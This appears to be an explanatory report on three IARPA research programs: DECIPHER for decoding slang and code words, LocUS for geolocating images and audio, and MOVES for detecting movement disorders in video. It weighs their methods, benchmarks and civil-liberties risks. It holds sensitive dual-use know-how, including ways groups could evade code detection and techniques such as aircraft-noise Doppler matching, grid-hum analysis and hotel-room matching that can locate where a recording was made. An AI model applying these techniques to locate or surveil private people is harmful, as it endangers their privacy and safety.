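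Working in many languages adds false alarms. The software may treat everyday words as new if it has processed little text in a language, or if someone switches languages mid-sentence. It would be better to look for terms in the original language and translate afterward than to translate everything into English first, because a translation model may replace a strange phrase with a smooth English one and remove the clue.

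None of these methods can find a coded message that makes sense when read literally and fits the rest of the conversation. For example, "Buy carrots on the way home" could be an instruction to collect a rifle. Only outside information could reveal the code, such as the recipient driving to a warehouse instead of a shop.

### Three messages about umbrellas

The second task is to write a glossary of the terms, often from very little context. IARPA is especially interested in systems that can produce likely definitions from "limited attestations", meaning only a few recorded uses of a term.

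Suppose an analyst has three messages from a group suspected of smuggling. The first is "Bring two umbrellas to the garage." The analyst gives an 80% chance that "umbrellas" means real umbrellas, and a 5% chance each that it means guns, phones, scanners that pick up police radio, or jammers that block tracking signals.

The next message is "Charge the umbrellas before Friday." Nobody charges an ordinary umbrella or a gun, so suppose the message is 100 times as likely if the word means one of the three electronic devices. The last message is "Keep one umbrella on while you drive, so we don't get stopped." A scanner fits best, because it would let the driver hear where the police are. Suppose a jammer fits half as well, and a phone with a navigation app one-fifth as well.

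To update the chances, the software multiplies each one by how well the meaning fits the new message, then rescales the results so that they add up to 100%:

| Meaning | After message 1 | After message 2 | After message 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary umbrella | 80% | 5% | 0.1% |
| Gun | 5% | 0.3% | Under 0.1% |
| Phone | 5% | 32% | 12% |
| Police-radio scanner | 5% | 32% | 59% |
| Signal jammer | 5% | 32% | 29% |

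The messages almost completely rule out two meanings but leave three possible. A glossary that gave only "police-radio scanner" would leave out the 41% chance that this meaning is wrong. A more useful entry would list all three meanings, the messages that support each, and the kind of evidence that would settle the question. For example, a later message that an umbrella "heard nothing all night" would point strongly to a scanner.

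The percentages also depend on which meanings are listed. A small drone that watches the road ahead needs charging and could stay on during a drive, but it gets zero probability because it is not on the list. The software should keep some probability for meanings nobody has thought of, and for the possibility that the first message was about actual umbrellas and only the later ones were in code.

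### How software could propose a definition

Word statistics can suggest what general type of thing a coded term refers to. "Umbrella" appears here near "charge" and "on", as names of electronic devices often do. Embeddings make the comparison more precise by matching the term to known words that appear in similar sentences. But words with opposite meanings often appear in similar sentences too. For example, people charge, carry and switch on both scanners, which receive radio signals, and jammers, which block them.

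A language model can also propose several meanings and test each one. It replaces "umbrella" with "scanner" in all three messages, checks whether they still make sense, and then does the same with "jammer" and "phone". These checks could supply the figures for how well each meaning fits. The software could also search the rest of the collection for other uses of the word, though it would have to check that the same group wrote them.

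The main danger is that a language model will give a wrong definition that sounds confident. It can write an equally fluent definition from one example or 300. It may also rely on slang meanings it learned in training. For example, "snow" is old slang for cocaine, so a model used to find drug dealers could mistake a message about a ski trip for one about drugs.

Zhang and colleagues found that models differ widely in how readily they decline to answer when asked about gaps in satellite imagery. Defining terms is a different task, but DECIPHER's teams should run a similar test. They could include terms that no one could define from the messages provided, and count how often the system declines to define them.

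IARPA also wants software that annotates messages with the social and contextual factors that affect their meaning. "You're dead" is a threat in some conversations and a joke in others, such as a chat between friends playing a video game. To tell them apart, the software would need to consider who the speakers are, how they usually talk to each other and what they are doing.

### Terms in speech

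Speech recognition software tends to choose familiar words, so it can replace a new word in a recording with a similar-sounding old one before the search for terms begins. During the COVID pandemic, some people wrote "coof" to get past software that filtered posts about the disease. If someone said it aloud, a transcript might contain "cough" instead.

Ordinary words used as code are easier to transcribe than unfamiliar terms because the software's vocabulary already includes them. But the software might still replace an odd word with one that fits the sentence better. A DECIPHER system could reduce both problems by keeping the original audio and several possible transcripts of each unclear passage.

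It is unclear how much of this IARPA will test. Its web page includes speech in the program's goal, but Sweetspot's summary of the final program attachment mentions only multilingual text. In May, bidders raised the role of transcription in the evaluations. If the testers provide accurate transcripts, a good score would be weak evidence of how well a system handles recordings.

### When a meaning changes

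DECIPHER should also detect "concept drift", which here means a change in how people use a term. Suppose the smugglers start to write "sleep at the umbrella" in June. "Umbrella" now seems to mean a place, and a glossary entry from January would mislead readers.

To detect this, software can average the embeddings of all the January uses, do the same for June, and compare the two averages. A common measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated:

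Cosine similarity = (A · B) ÷ (|A| × |B|)

Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers or more, but this example uses two. If the January average is (0.9, 0.1) and the June average is (0.3, 0.8), the similarity is 0.35 ÷ 0.77, or about 0.45. If most other words in the group's messages score above 0.9 over the same months, the group has probably started using "umbrella" differently.

If the word appears only a few times, the averages will differ by chance. The software can estimate by how much by splitting the January uses into two random halves and comparing their averages. A real difference doesn't necessarily reflect a new meaning, because the group may have started to discuss a different subject, or a new member may use the word literally. A person would have to read some of the messages to find out.

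The system should keep the old definition when it adds a new one, because the old one still applies to the January messages. Each entry should therefore record the dates and the group it applies to.

### How to score a definition

IARPA's web page for DECIPHER gives no performance targets or test schedule, although the final program attachment does include metrics, according to Sweetspot.

Precision and recall would suit the detection task, but definitions are harder to score because people can word the same meaning in many ways. Counting shared words would be a poor method. "Device that receives police radio" and "device that blocks police radio" share four of their five words, but the first describes a scanner and the second a jammer. Human judges could compare the meanings, perhaps with an AI model scoring the easy cases.

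The testers could also check whether the right definition is among a system's first three suggestions, and whether its confidence figures are reliable. If a system gives 100 definitions a 60% chance of being right, about 60 should be right. An analyst could work with a system that was often unsure, provided the definitions it was unsure about were the ones more likely to be wrong.

Good test material will be hard to find. A commercial language model may have seen published slang during training, so a correct definition would not prove that it can work out meaning from context. Real codes from private messages avoid this problem, but often nobody outside the group knows for certain what they mean. The testers could pay people to invent codes and use them in conversation. The testers would then know the right answers, but the participants might use their codes more consistently than real smugglers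 do.

### Dialects that look like code

The draft's definition refers to a typical non-expert user, so what counts as specialized language depends heavily on whom the testers have in mind. Millions of people know "finna", which means "about to" in African American English, but software that compares messages with standard written English could flag it as specialized language every time.

Suppose a system wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages in standard English and 3% of those in a dialect. Speakers of the dialect would be flagged three times as often for harmless messages, without having hidden anything. The overall false-alarm rate would barely reflect this difference if the test contained few messages in the dialect, so the testers should report the rate for each dialect separately.

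Software can also misread grammar. In African American English, "he be at the warehouse" means he is usually there. A system that translated it as "he is at the warehouse" could lead someone to look for him at the wrong time, even though it recognized every word. Teams can reduce these errors by including each dialect in their ordinary background text and asking its speakers to check the results. Learning a dialect should be easier than breaking a code, because its speakers have no reason to keep its meaning secret.

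### Will speakers just change the code?

One objection to DECIPHER is that people will stop using a code once they know someone has broken it. IARPA partly accepts this, describing language as something people can adapt quickly "to evade detection". The Sociable notes that terms such as "coof" got past filters only briefly, which suggests that a code may soon stop being useful both to the people using it and to those trying to detect it.

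IARPA replies that the program will "compress the discovery cycle", so that analysts understand new terms sooner. How much this helps depends on how long a code lasts. If a group changes its code every 30 days and analysts need 20 days to work out each one, they can read messages as they arrive for ten days out of every 30. A tool that cut the work to five days would raise this to 25 days.

If the group changed its code every week, the tool would let the analysts read new messages for two days out of seven. Without it, they would always be too late. If the group changed its code every four days, even the tool would be too slow. The analysts could still read stored messages afterward, which might reveal who was involved, but not in time to stop anything.

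Changing a code is also hard on the people who use it, because everyone has to learn the new words and someone will probably forget them or ask what they mean. The new word often appears in the same kinds of sentence as the old one. If the smugglers replace "umbrella" with "candle" and write "charge the candles before Friday", software that can recognize the old pattern could connect the two words almost at once.

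More careful groups could avoid this by choosing code words that fit their sentences. If they said "phones" when they meant scanners, "charge the phones before Friday" would look normal. They could also agree in person on a harmless sentence, such as one about a sick aunt, as the signal to start, and use it only once. A group that knew about the software could plant messages to make it produce the wrong definition.

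The reply is therefore strongest for large groups that have to communicate often and quickly. When soldiers give orders by radio, for example, hundreds of people may need to know the same code, and they cannot easily replace it every few days. DECIPHER would be much less useful against a few people who know each other well and rarely write anything down.

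## LocUS: finding where a recording was made

Suppose an investigator has a video of a trafficking victim in a hotel room. The curtains are closed, nobody names the place, and the sender has removed the file's metadata, which can include GPS coordinates. LocUS's software would use the video's images and sound to estimate where it was recorded.

Reading coordinates from metadata is much easier, but it works only if the coordinates are still in the file and unaltered. Tracking a phone means following its signals or the positions its apps report, whereas LocUS would locate a single recording, perhaps long after the camera has moved. LocUS would not identify the people in the video, although an exact address could lead investigators to a name.

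The program's full name is Location Using Sound, but IARPA's draft covers still images and video as well as audio. It excludes face and voice recognition, and methods that work only outdoors, only in certain regions or only on one type of material. For example, a team could not submit a system that relies on birdsong alone, but could include birdsong in a larger system. The testers will score sound and pictures separately to see how much each contributes. They may also ask for the position of an object in the scene, such as a distant tower, instead of the camera's position.

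The rules on how teams may use speech are less clear. The ban on voice recognition should not rule out noticing that people are speaking Romanian, because that does not identify anyone. Bidders asked about biometrics and speech recognition in May, according to Sweetspot.

### One part in 32 million

The draft accuracy target is a CE90 of less than 250 meters, meaning that 90% of estimates should fall within that distance of the true location. The system should also answer in less than five minutes when searching a continent, which the draft defines as 2,500 kilometers. If that means a square with sides of 2,500 kilometers, the search area is 6.25 million square kilometers, about 32 million times the area of a circle with a 250-meter radius.

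The draft specifies the 2,500 kilometers only for the time limit, so the accuracy target may also apply to smaller searches. IARPA plans to test areas ranging from neighborhoods to continents. In a neighborhood of five by five kilometers, the same circle covers about 1/127 of the area, so the testers should report a separate CE90 for each size of area.

The choice of clips matters just as much. If 20% of them show nothing that hints at a location, such as a few silent seconds of a white wall, a system could meet the target only by luck. The draft also doesn't explain how to score a clip for which the system gives no location. If such clips didn't count, a system could meet the target by answering only the easy ones.

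### Clues in pictures and sound

Most videos don't show a famous landmark that would give away the location at once, but architecture, road markings, writing and plants can still narrow the search. *Where on Earth?* (2025), a test of AI models' geolocation skills, gives examples such as blue street name plates, the vegetation of the Andean highlands and traffic on the left. Traffic on the left narrows the search to Britain, Japan, Kenya and dozens of other places, and a shop sign in Swahili would then point to Kenya or Tanzania.

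Some clues are less reliable. *Evaluation of Geolocation Capabilities of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) sorted the clues that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro mentioned into 16 types and compared the average error for each type. Answers that relied on vehicles tended to be far off, probably because manufacturers sell the same cars in many countries.

Speech is usually the most useful sound. *The Sonar Moment* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI models that process audio, found that trains and waves also helped, while rain and engine noise did not, since they sound much the same everywhere. In one clip, Gemini 3 Pro picked out the Islamic call to prayer, French speech, seagulls and coastal wind. Few places have all four, though each is common. Sirens vary between countries. Echoes can show whether a room is large or has hard walls, but that does little to identify the city.

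Birds and insects help because each species lives only in certain areas. If a recording contains three species, it probably comes from a place where all three ranges overlap. In *Bioacoustic Geolocation*, Chasmai, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested the limits of this idea by giving a model a complete list of the species at each location, which no short recording could provide. The median error was still 15 kilometers, 60 times LocUS's target radius. With only ten species from each list, the median error rose to 325 kilometers.

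### The hum of the electricity grid

Mains electricity alternates about 60 times a second in North America and 50 times in Europe and Australia. The exact frequency drifts slightly as demand for power changes, and the drift is nearly the same throughout a connected grid. A microphone can pick up the current's faint hum from lights and appliances, and the current can also affect the frames of a video.

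Software measures the hum's frequency second by second (for example, 49.98, 49.99 and 50.02 hertz) and compares the pattern with stored records from different grids. A close match shows which grid the recording came from and when it was made. *InterGridNet* (2025) instead uses a neural network to classify recordings by grid.

The hum is especially useful indoors, where there may be no other clue to the region. But a single grid serves most of continental Europe, so a match might show only that the hotel is somewhere between Portugal and Poland. A 40-second clip also contains so little drift that it could match many moments in a year of records, and a still photo has no sequence to match.

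Researchers are trying to use small local differences to find where in a grid a recording was made. The Sociable reported that in January 2026 Australia's University of the Sunshine Coast was looking for a company to commercialize its patented method for doing this with smartphone videos. LocUS would need a similar method to narrow the location from a grid to a city, and then other clues to find the building.

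### Locating a recording from passing aircraft

Aircraft noise can locate a recording far more precisely. In November 2026 a YouTuber called Colsto used it to find the camera behind a recording that showed only a still image of some trees (Hawking, 2026, *A YouTuber Figured Out How to Find Almost Anyone Using Airplane Sounds*). Colsto knew only the date and that the camera was somewhere in the continental United States.

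The method uses the Doppler effect, which makes a plane sound higher as it approaches and lower as it leaves:

Pitch heard = true pitch × speed of sound ÷ (speed of sound − plane's speed toward the microphone)

For example, if a propeller plane makes an 80-hertz tone and flies at 70 meters a second, its pitch falls from about 101 hertz to about 66 as it passes overhead. According to *Determining Location By Listening For Airplanes* (Beckendorf, 2026), the size of the fall depends on the plane's speed, and how long the fall takes depends on the plane's distance. Most aircraft broadcast their position, altitude and speed, and public websites keep the records. Software can use these records to calculate what a microphone at any spot should have picked up.

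Colsto found two planes in the recording, 920 seconds apart. Comparing their sounds with flight records gave about 70,000 possible locations. Colsto cut these to about 15,000 by looking for places where two planes had passed 920 seconds apart and no others should have been audible. Colsto then used the exact shapes of the two planes' sound curves to narrow the search to one area, and found the camera's position with the help of Google Street View.

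The search area was larger than LocUS's, which is a continent. TechRadar's *YouTuber discovers aircraft noise trick that can geolocate your videos* reports that the method is accurate to within 100 meters with as little as 60 seconds of audio. Sound can therefore sometimes meet the accuracy target, but one person's successes with chosen recordings do not show how often it would.

LocUS teams would also lack some of Colsto's advantages. Clips may come without a date, no person can help during the test, and some regions have few planes or poor flight records. Teams could use the grid hum to work out the date, but clips often won't contain both hum and plane noise, since hum is strongest near electrical equipment and planes are easiest to hear outdoors.

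### From clues to coordinates

Early systems divided the world into cells and used a model trained to choose the one containing the camera. This method is simple, but its answer is always the center of the cell, even if the camera was near the edge. The smallest cells that Chasmai and colleagues used covered about 86,000 square kilometers, roughly the size of Austria, so the answer could be about 180 kilometers off even when the model chose the correct cell. To guarantee an answer within 250 meters, a system would need about 38 million hexagonal cells for LocUS's continent, and most would have no training photos.

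Retrieval systems use embeddings to search a database of images from known places for those most similar to the new image. They can be very accurate if the database includes the same building. But much of the world has few photos taken from the ground, according to *Finder Proposers Day Brief* (Crisman, 2011), a briefing for bidders on an earlier IARPA program.

Satellites cover those places, but matching a street-level photo to a view from above is difficult. In April 2026, IARPA (2026) announced a contest to match photos whose rough location the contestants already know. A LocUS team could use the same technique to refine an answer after other clues have narrowed the search to a small area.

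A multimodal AI model, which can process images and often sound as well as text, can instead reason about the clues. It might read a bus timetable, recognize the language and match yellow trams to a city that has them. *GeoVista* (2025) describes a model that can also search the web. These models work better for unfamiliar places, but they can invent details and often can't narrow a city down to a street.

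*GeoRouter* (Jia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared one retrieval system with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Retrieval placed more photos within one kilometer of where they were taken, while Gemini placed more within 25 and 200 kilometers. The paper's own system chooses between the two answers and did better than either method alone. LocUS teams could go further and use a reasoning model to find the city, then retrieval to find the street.

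The five-minute limit is probably easier to meet than the accuracy target. A computer can compare one embedding with 32 million others in seconds, so speed matters less than having the right reference images. An AI agent that searches the web or examines a video frame by frame could take longer.

### Earlier attempts: Finder and Soundscapes

IARPA began a similar program, Finder, in 2011. IARPA's *Finder* describes the systems of the time as working best in populated or touristy areas with notable features such as mountains or buildings. Finder was meant to work anywhere on land, but only outdoors and with an analyst's help. It could run for up to 54 months, compared with 15 for LocUS.

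By the end of the program, Finder's systems were supposed to correctly locate more than 85% of images and videos within an area of up to 500,000 square kilometers. Each search could take an hour, plus ten minutes of an analyst's time. The limit on false alarms was 0.00005 per square kilometer, which allowed up to 25 wrong locations in an area that size. Finder could therefore succeed by giving an analyst a shortlist, whereas LocUS's target is based on a single answer in an area more than 12 times as large.

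Finder also had to show the analyst how it had calculated the probability of each location. LocUS's draft makes explanations optional, which seems a step backward, because an investigator could check "the siren is Italian" much faster than coordinates alone. Trajectory's *Solving Intelligence Problems with S&T* later reported that Finder was moving to government agencies, but IARPA's page on the program gives no test results.

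The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) posed a much narrower problem in October 2020, when it launched Soundscapes, a contest with $100,000 in prizes (NGA, 2020). Contestants had to identify which of eight cities a recording came from, so a random guess would be right 12.5% of the time. All the winners turned the sound into spectrograms, images that show how strong each pitch is over time, and trained image-recognition networks on them. One winner combined 40 networks.

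NGA gave separate prizes for recordings with and without speech, but its announcement of the winners included no accuracy figures. Even a perfect score would have shown only that software could tell eight known cities apart, not that it could recognize a ninth, let alone find a street within a city.

### How close current systems come

The best recent results are still far from LocUS's target:

| Test | Material | Best system | Result |
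|---|---|---|---|
| IM2GPS3K | Photos | GeoRouter | 20.8% within 1 km |
| YFCC4K | Photos | GeoRouter | 33.0% within 1 km |
| GeoGuesser Bench, championship rounds | Street View | Claude Opus 4.8 | Average score equal to a 207 km error |
| AGL1K | Sound clips | Gemini 3 Pro | 7% within 1 km |
| iNatSounds | Mostly wildlife sounds | AG-CLIP | 6.4% within 25 km |
| LocUS draft target | Images, video and audio | None yet | 90% within 250 meters |

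A circle with a radius of one kilometer has 16 times the area of LocUS's circle, so the shares within 250 meters would be lower still. Progress on photos has been steady but slow. In 2016 a leading system placed 8.5% of the IM2GPS3K photos within one kilometer, and a decade later the figure was 20.8%.

Ordinary photos often contain few clues, which may partly explain the low scores. Many newer tests leave out images that nobody could locate. They may also leave out famous landmarks, which models have probably seen many times in training. LocUS's testers will also have to decide what to leave out, and their decision could change the results as much as a better model would.

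*GeoGuesser Bench* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models on Google Street View, where they could turn the camera and move along the road. Some of the locations came from the championship of GeoGuessr, a game in which players guess where a view is. Taking the better of the two finalists' guesses in each round, the average score was equivalent to a 70-kilometer error. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, had an average score equivalent to a 207-kilometer error. The comparison is rough, because the players had one minute and a map, while the models had up to 40 steps and no map. The study did not include the newer Claude Opus 5.5, which might do better.

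GeoGuessr's scoring is a poor guide to LocUS because it barely distinguishes small errors. An error of 250 meters scores about 4,999 out of 5,000, and an error of ten kilometers scores about 4,967. More encouragingly for short clips with a fixed view, Opus 4.8 kept 98% of its score when Mao and colleagues cut each view to its top or bottom half, though Gemini 3.1 Pro kept only 33%.

Scores in the study also depend heavily on how it counts clips that a system declines to locate. On 80 locations outside the championship, GPT-5.2 averaged 1,243 points when a missing answer counted as zero, but 4,324 on the locations it did answer. An investigator may well prefer a system that answers rarely but accurately, so IARPA should report both averages.

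Models do much worse with sound alone. Zhang and colleagues built the AGL1K test by picking 1,444 clips that seemed possible to locate, from 72 countries and territories. Gemini 3 Pro's average error was 2,181 kilometers, almost the full width of LocUS's continent. The average was 1,548 kilometers for clips with speech and 3,727 for clips without it. The best models often erred by treating one clue as decisive, such as a language spoken in many countries.

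The best system by Chasmai and colleagues had a median error of 1,082 kilometers on iNatSounds. When the researchers combined recordings from the same 36-square-kilometer area over a year, the share of estimates within 200 kilometers of the true location rose from 17.2% to 25.9%. An agency could similarly combine several videos from an unknown place if it knew that they all came from there.

None of these tests scores systems on picture and sound together, which is LocUS's main idea. *Where on Earth?* took some of its questions from video challenges but gave the models only a single frame. The existing scores are therefore little help in estimating how much sound would add. If pictures alone placed 21% of clips within a kilometer and sound alone placed 7%, a system that chose between the two answers could reach at most 28%. A system that combined the clues could do better, because a picture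 might leave 20 possible train stations and an announcement in Dutch might rule out all but one.

A video's sound and picture can also indicate different places. Chasmai and colleagues tried their method on scenes from four films in which viewers had noticed wildlife sounds that did not fit the setting. The locations inferred from the sound and from the picture were between 4,480 and 9,092 kilometers apart. Averaging the two would give a place that matched neither, so a LocUS system should instead warn the user that someone may have replaced the soundtrack.

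### The hotel room

A recording made in a hotel room with closed curtains is hard to locate because it shows no street signs, buildings or plants, and hotels of the same chain may have nearly identical rooms. Traffickers often photograph victims in hotel rooms, according to *Computer Vision for Multimedia Geolocation in Human Trafficking Investigation* (2024). If investigators can identify the hotel, they may find other victims there.

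Still, a hotel room is easier to find than a random spot on a map, because there are lists of hotels. Suppose the search area has 100,000 of them. The electrical sockets might show that the room is in a country with 8,000 hotels. *Plug to Place* (2025) uses sockets for indoor geolocation in this way. The furniture might then match a chain with 200 hotels in that country. If their rooms all look alike, the picture can't narrow the search further, and a guess has a 1 in 200 chance of being right. If the microphone also picked up a tram bell, and only ten of those hotels are near a tram line, the chance rises to 1 in 10, which is still far below 90%.

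Photos of each hotel's rooms could settle the question, because carpets, pictures and lamp positions often differ. The Hotels-50K dataset has more than a million images from 50,000 hotels. Only 13,900 of them have photos that travelers took with TraffickCam, an app for this purpose. The rest have only images from travel websites, which look less like the photos in trafficking cases. LocUS's draft mentions hotel rooms as an example of where the testers might supply reference images.

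A commercial tool already does something similar. *AI Company Lets Cops Pinpoint Specific Houses* (Cox, 2026) describes Raven, formerly GeoSpy, which matches interior photos to images of particular properties, apparently including those on rental and real estate websites. In one company video, Raven traced a photo of a washer and dryer to an Airbnb rental in Charlotte, North Carolina, within seconds. In another, it identified a hotel. The Los Angeles police and the Miami-Dade sheriff's office have bought access to Raven.

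These demonstrations suggest that LocUS's target is realistic for rooms that appear in a good database. But the company chose the examples, and Cox's report gives no error rates. The user also selected a region before searching, and some features seem to depend on a model for a particular city. Raven's method would be little help in locating a basement, a tent or a private home that nobody has advertised.

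*GeoContext* (2026) asked AI models whether a photo was taken within 150 meters of a named place, and found that they sometimes confirmed false claims. Investigators who suspect a particular hotel would therefore be safer having the system rank it against several similar hotels, without revealing which one they suspect.

### The use missing from the public summary

The draft lists human trafficking, hostage recovery and the "localization of malign actors using social media or confiscated devices" among LocUS's uses. IARPA's public summary, *LocUS*, keeps the first two but leaves out malign actors, as does the page for the January briefing. Both lists end with "other intelligence and law enforcement use cases", which could easily include them. IARPA may have shortened the list without dropping this use.

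The missing use, finding malign actors on social media, could affect far more people than the other two. A hostage video usually comes from a known crime, and the hostage wants to be found. But an agency looking for malign actors could run the software on posts by large numbers of people, most of whom have done nothing wrong. The draft doesn't define "malign actor" and leaves it to the law to limit when an agency may locate someone this way.

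The consequences of a mistake would also depend on the purpose of the search. In a hostage case, police with a wrong location might lose hours and search the wrong building. In a search for a malign actor, an agency could start to watch someone whose only connection to the video is living nearby. Even if an estimate met the target, a circle with a 250-meter radius would contain about 4,000 residents in a city as dense as Paris.

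## MOVES: recognizing neurological disorders in ordinary video

MOVES would help clinicians recognize neurological disorders in video that wasn't filmed for medical use. Suppose a phone video shows a man of about 70 crossing a hotel lobby in a winter coat. His right arm hardly swings, and his right hand shakes. He may have Parkinson's disease, or he may have a sore shoulder and have drunk too much coffee. A neurologist who met him would ask when the shaking began, bend his arm to feel for stiffness and watch him tap his fingers, but the software would have only the video.

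### What IARPA is asking for

IARPA wants software that measures how someone moves, picks out the clips most worth a clinician's time, and supports a clinician's diagnosis. But part of what it asks for comes close to diagnosis without a clinician.

The Sociable's *US spy tech agency IARPA 'MOVES' to diagnose people's neurological conditions* (2026) quotes two tasks from IARPA's draft. In the first, the user selects a person in a video, and the software animates that person's movements in two ways, as a stick figure that includes the hands and fingers and as a simulated body without clothes. Medical professionals would use both animations alongside the original video.

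In the second task, the software picks out clips of about 15 seconds and ranks them by a "diagnosis score". The user sets the score above which the software reports a condition. IARPA's heading for this task includes "perform diagnosis", and software that reports Parkinson's disease whenever a score passes 70 is in effect diagnosing it. Sweetspot's summary of the final program attachment still includes the animated skeleton, the ranking and the diagnosis.

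IARPA promises on its *MOVES* web page that the algorithms will not be "designed to replace medical professionals". But an analyst with no medical training could set a threshold and read the result, unless the agency's own rules required a clinician.

IARPA requires the score to rise with the likelihood of the condition, but it doesn't have to be a probability. A clip that scores 80 is more likely to show Parkinson's disease than one that scores 60, but the chance that it does could still be only 10%.

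### Six conditions

IARPA's web page mentions only "a small set" of conditions. The Sociable lists six, and IARPA may have changed the list in the final announcement.

| Condition | What a video might show | What could hide or imitate it |
|---|---|---|
| Parkinson's disease | Slow, small movements, a hand that shakes at rest, an arm that hardly swings | A shoulder injury, or a hand in a pocket |
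| Huntington's disease | Irregular, dance-like movements that the person can't control (chorea) | Fidgeting, or side effects of some drugs |
| Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) | Weakness, such as a foot that drags | A trapped nerve |
| Cerebellar ataxia | An unsteady walk with the feet wide apart, hands that miss their target | Alcohol |
| Essential tremor | Hands that shake when the person uses them | Caffeine, cold or nerves |
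| Dystonia | Twisted postures, often of the neck or a hand | A stiff neck, or a heavy bag |

ALS may be the hardest of the six to recognize because its early stages often cause weakness and small twitches under the skin, and a moving skeleton shows neither directly. Parkinson's disease and essential tremor are hard to tell apart because both make the hands shake. Parkinson's tremor is usually strongest at rest and essential tremor when the hands are in use, but a 15-second clip may show only one of those situations.

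### From video to diagnosis

Most systems work in three steps. The first is pose estimation, in which software marks the same points on the body in every frame. *Deep Learning Pose Estimation for Phenotyping of Co-Occurring Hyperkinetic Movement Disorders* (Cif, Demailly and colleagues, 2026) used a model that marks 17 points, such as the shoulders, wrists and knees. These are enough to study how someone walks, but MOVES also needs points on the fingers.

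The second step turns the paths of those points into features, which are numbers that describe the movement. If a wrist moves back and forth 50 times in ten seconds, the tremor has a frequency of 5 hertz. The distance between two landings of the same foot is the stride length, and dividing it by the time between them gives the walking speed. For each ten-second stretch of video, Cif and colleagues calculated 22 features for each of the 17 points, or 374 in all.

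In the third step, a classifier compares these features with those of people whose condition doctors already know, and scores each stretch of video. The software then has to combine the scores in a way that allows for signs that may come and go, such as a tremor. Cif and colleagues used the 90th percentile of a patient's scores, so a sign could count even if it was absent from most of the video.

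Poor video causes problems at every step:

| Problem | Skeleton | Features | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose clothing | The marked points follow the cloth, not the joints | Swaying fabric adds movement or hides a tremor | A heavy coat can look like stiffness |
| Odd camera angle | The software has to guess depth | Strides look too short | A healthy walk can resemble a shuffle |
| Blocked view | Points vanish, or the software guesses them | There is less movement to measure | A missing hand can remove the main sign |
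| Low frame rate | Fast hands blur or jump between frames | A tremor can have the wrong frequency | One kind of tremor can look like another |

The effect of the camera angle is easy to calculate if we ignore perspective:

Apparent stride = true stride × cosine of the angle between the walking direction and the picture

Someone with a 1.2-meter stride who walks at 60 degrees to the image plane, mostly toward the camera, appears to take 0.6-meter strides. Short strides are a common sign of Parkinson's disease. Software that reconstructs the skeleton in three dimensions can correct for this, but only if it estimates the walking direction accurately.

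A low frame rate can cause a worse mistake. A camera must take more than two frames per cycle to record a tremor's frequency correctly. At 30 frames a second, the software can correctly measure an essential tremor of 10 hertz, but at 15 frames a second the tremor appears to be 15 − 10, or 5 hertz, which is typical of Parkinson's disease. The software should therefore check the frame rate first and not measure tremors that are too fast for the video.

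Clothing is harder to correct for. In *Foundation-model-based multi-label phenotyping of combined hyperkinetic movement disorders*, Cif, Souei and colleagues (2026) replaced the 17 points with the patient's whole outline, which preserves more of the body's shape. But if the patient wears a long coat, the outline mostly follows the coat. The method was also less reliable when part of the body was out of frame, so they preferred full-body videos when adjusting the system for each clinic.

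They also produced three-dimensional body models from single frames, much like the animations IARPA wants, but used them only as illustrations. By default they made one model per second, far too few to show a tremor. A smoother animation could be more misleading, because the software would have to estimate the movement of any body parts hidden by clothes. Software trained mainly on healthy people might show a man in a robe walking normally when he isn't. The animation should mark which joints are estimated rather than visible in the video.

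### What the studies have found

Most of the research is on Parkinson's disease. In their September paper, Cif and colleagues cite a review of 71 studies, of which about three-quarters were on Parkinson's, nine on dystonia and four on essential tremor. None studied chorea, the main visible sign of Huntington's disease. For Parkinson's, the systematic review *AI Video Analysis in Parkinson’s Disease* (2025) lists accuracies of 81% to 100% for systems that analyze walking, and 75% to 95% for those that look for slow movement.

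The most relevant recent studies are small:

| Study | People tested | Video | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cif and colleagues, July 2026 | 21 patients and 4 healthy people | Smartphone video in one clinic | 153 of 200 labels correct |
| Cif and colleagues, June 2026 | 7 children with movement disorders | Routine clinic video | 47 of 56 labels correct |
| Cif and colleagues, September 2026 | 7 children and 15 adults with movement disorders | Routine and standardized clinic video | Dystonia found in all 22 |
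| Cheng and colleagues, 2025 | 12 people with Parkinson's and 12 without | Unscripted video in a home-like setting | 41.6% of turns in the right 45-degree band |

The three studies by Cif and colleagues look for eight signs, such as tremor and dystonia, rather than for diseases. In the July study, each of the 25 people had a yes-or-no label for each sign, 200 labels in all. The software got 153 of them (76.5%) right. But most of the signs were rare, and based on the counts in the September paper, which covers the same 25 people, always giving the more common answer for each sign would get about 156 right. The two papers may have defined the labels slightly differently, but the software clearly did no better than that. It did learn something, because it ranked people with a sign above people without it about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

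In *Simultaneous hyperkinetic movement disorders phenotyping*, Cif, Demailly and colleagues (2026) then took a system trained on the same 25 people and tried it on 12 children from outside that group. They used five of the children to adjust the final decision step and tested the system on the other seven. The adjustment raised accuracy from 80.4% to 83.9%, or from 45 to 47 correct labels out of 56 (eight signs for each of the seven children).

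The September results look much better. When the researchers counted only signs on which the clinicians agreed, the system found every case of dystonia and made no false alarms. But everyone tested had dystonia, so software that always answered "yes" would have done the same. The system also missed the tremor in four of 15 adults and did badly on myoclonus, a sudden jerk of the muscles. Neither test group included healthy people, so the study doesn't measure how often the system would flag a healthy person.

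*Your turn* (Cheng, Morgan and colleagues, 2025) came closer to MOVES's conditions, with baggy clothes and poor lighting. Its software had a simpler task, measuring how far people turned as they walked at home. The average error across 1,386 turns was 34.7 degrees. An error that large on a simpler task suggests that diagnosis from a stranger's video is a long way off.

The abstract of Martínez-García-Peña's *Video-Based Models for Movement Disorders (A Review)* describes video systems as rapidly approaching expert performance, though it also lists a shortage of public data and a lack of standard measures. Old recordings could ease the data shortage. In *Bridging pixel precision and clinical intuition*, Varela, Serratos Hernández and colleagues extracted 1,176 usable clips from 650 clinical videos. The clips last eight seconds on average, about half the length of those MOVES would rank.

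Even with better measurement, doctors would still have to work out which disease is causing a sign. The adults in the September study all had some tremor, but their diagnoses included Parkinson's disease, essential tremor and drug side effects. Doctors also rely on information that a video doesn't contain. *Towards a Visualizable, De-identified Synthetic Biomarker of Human Movement Disorders* lists the patient's history, family history and how the symptoms began, along with the physical examination.

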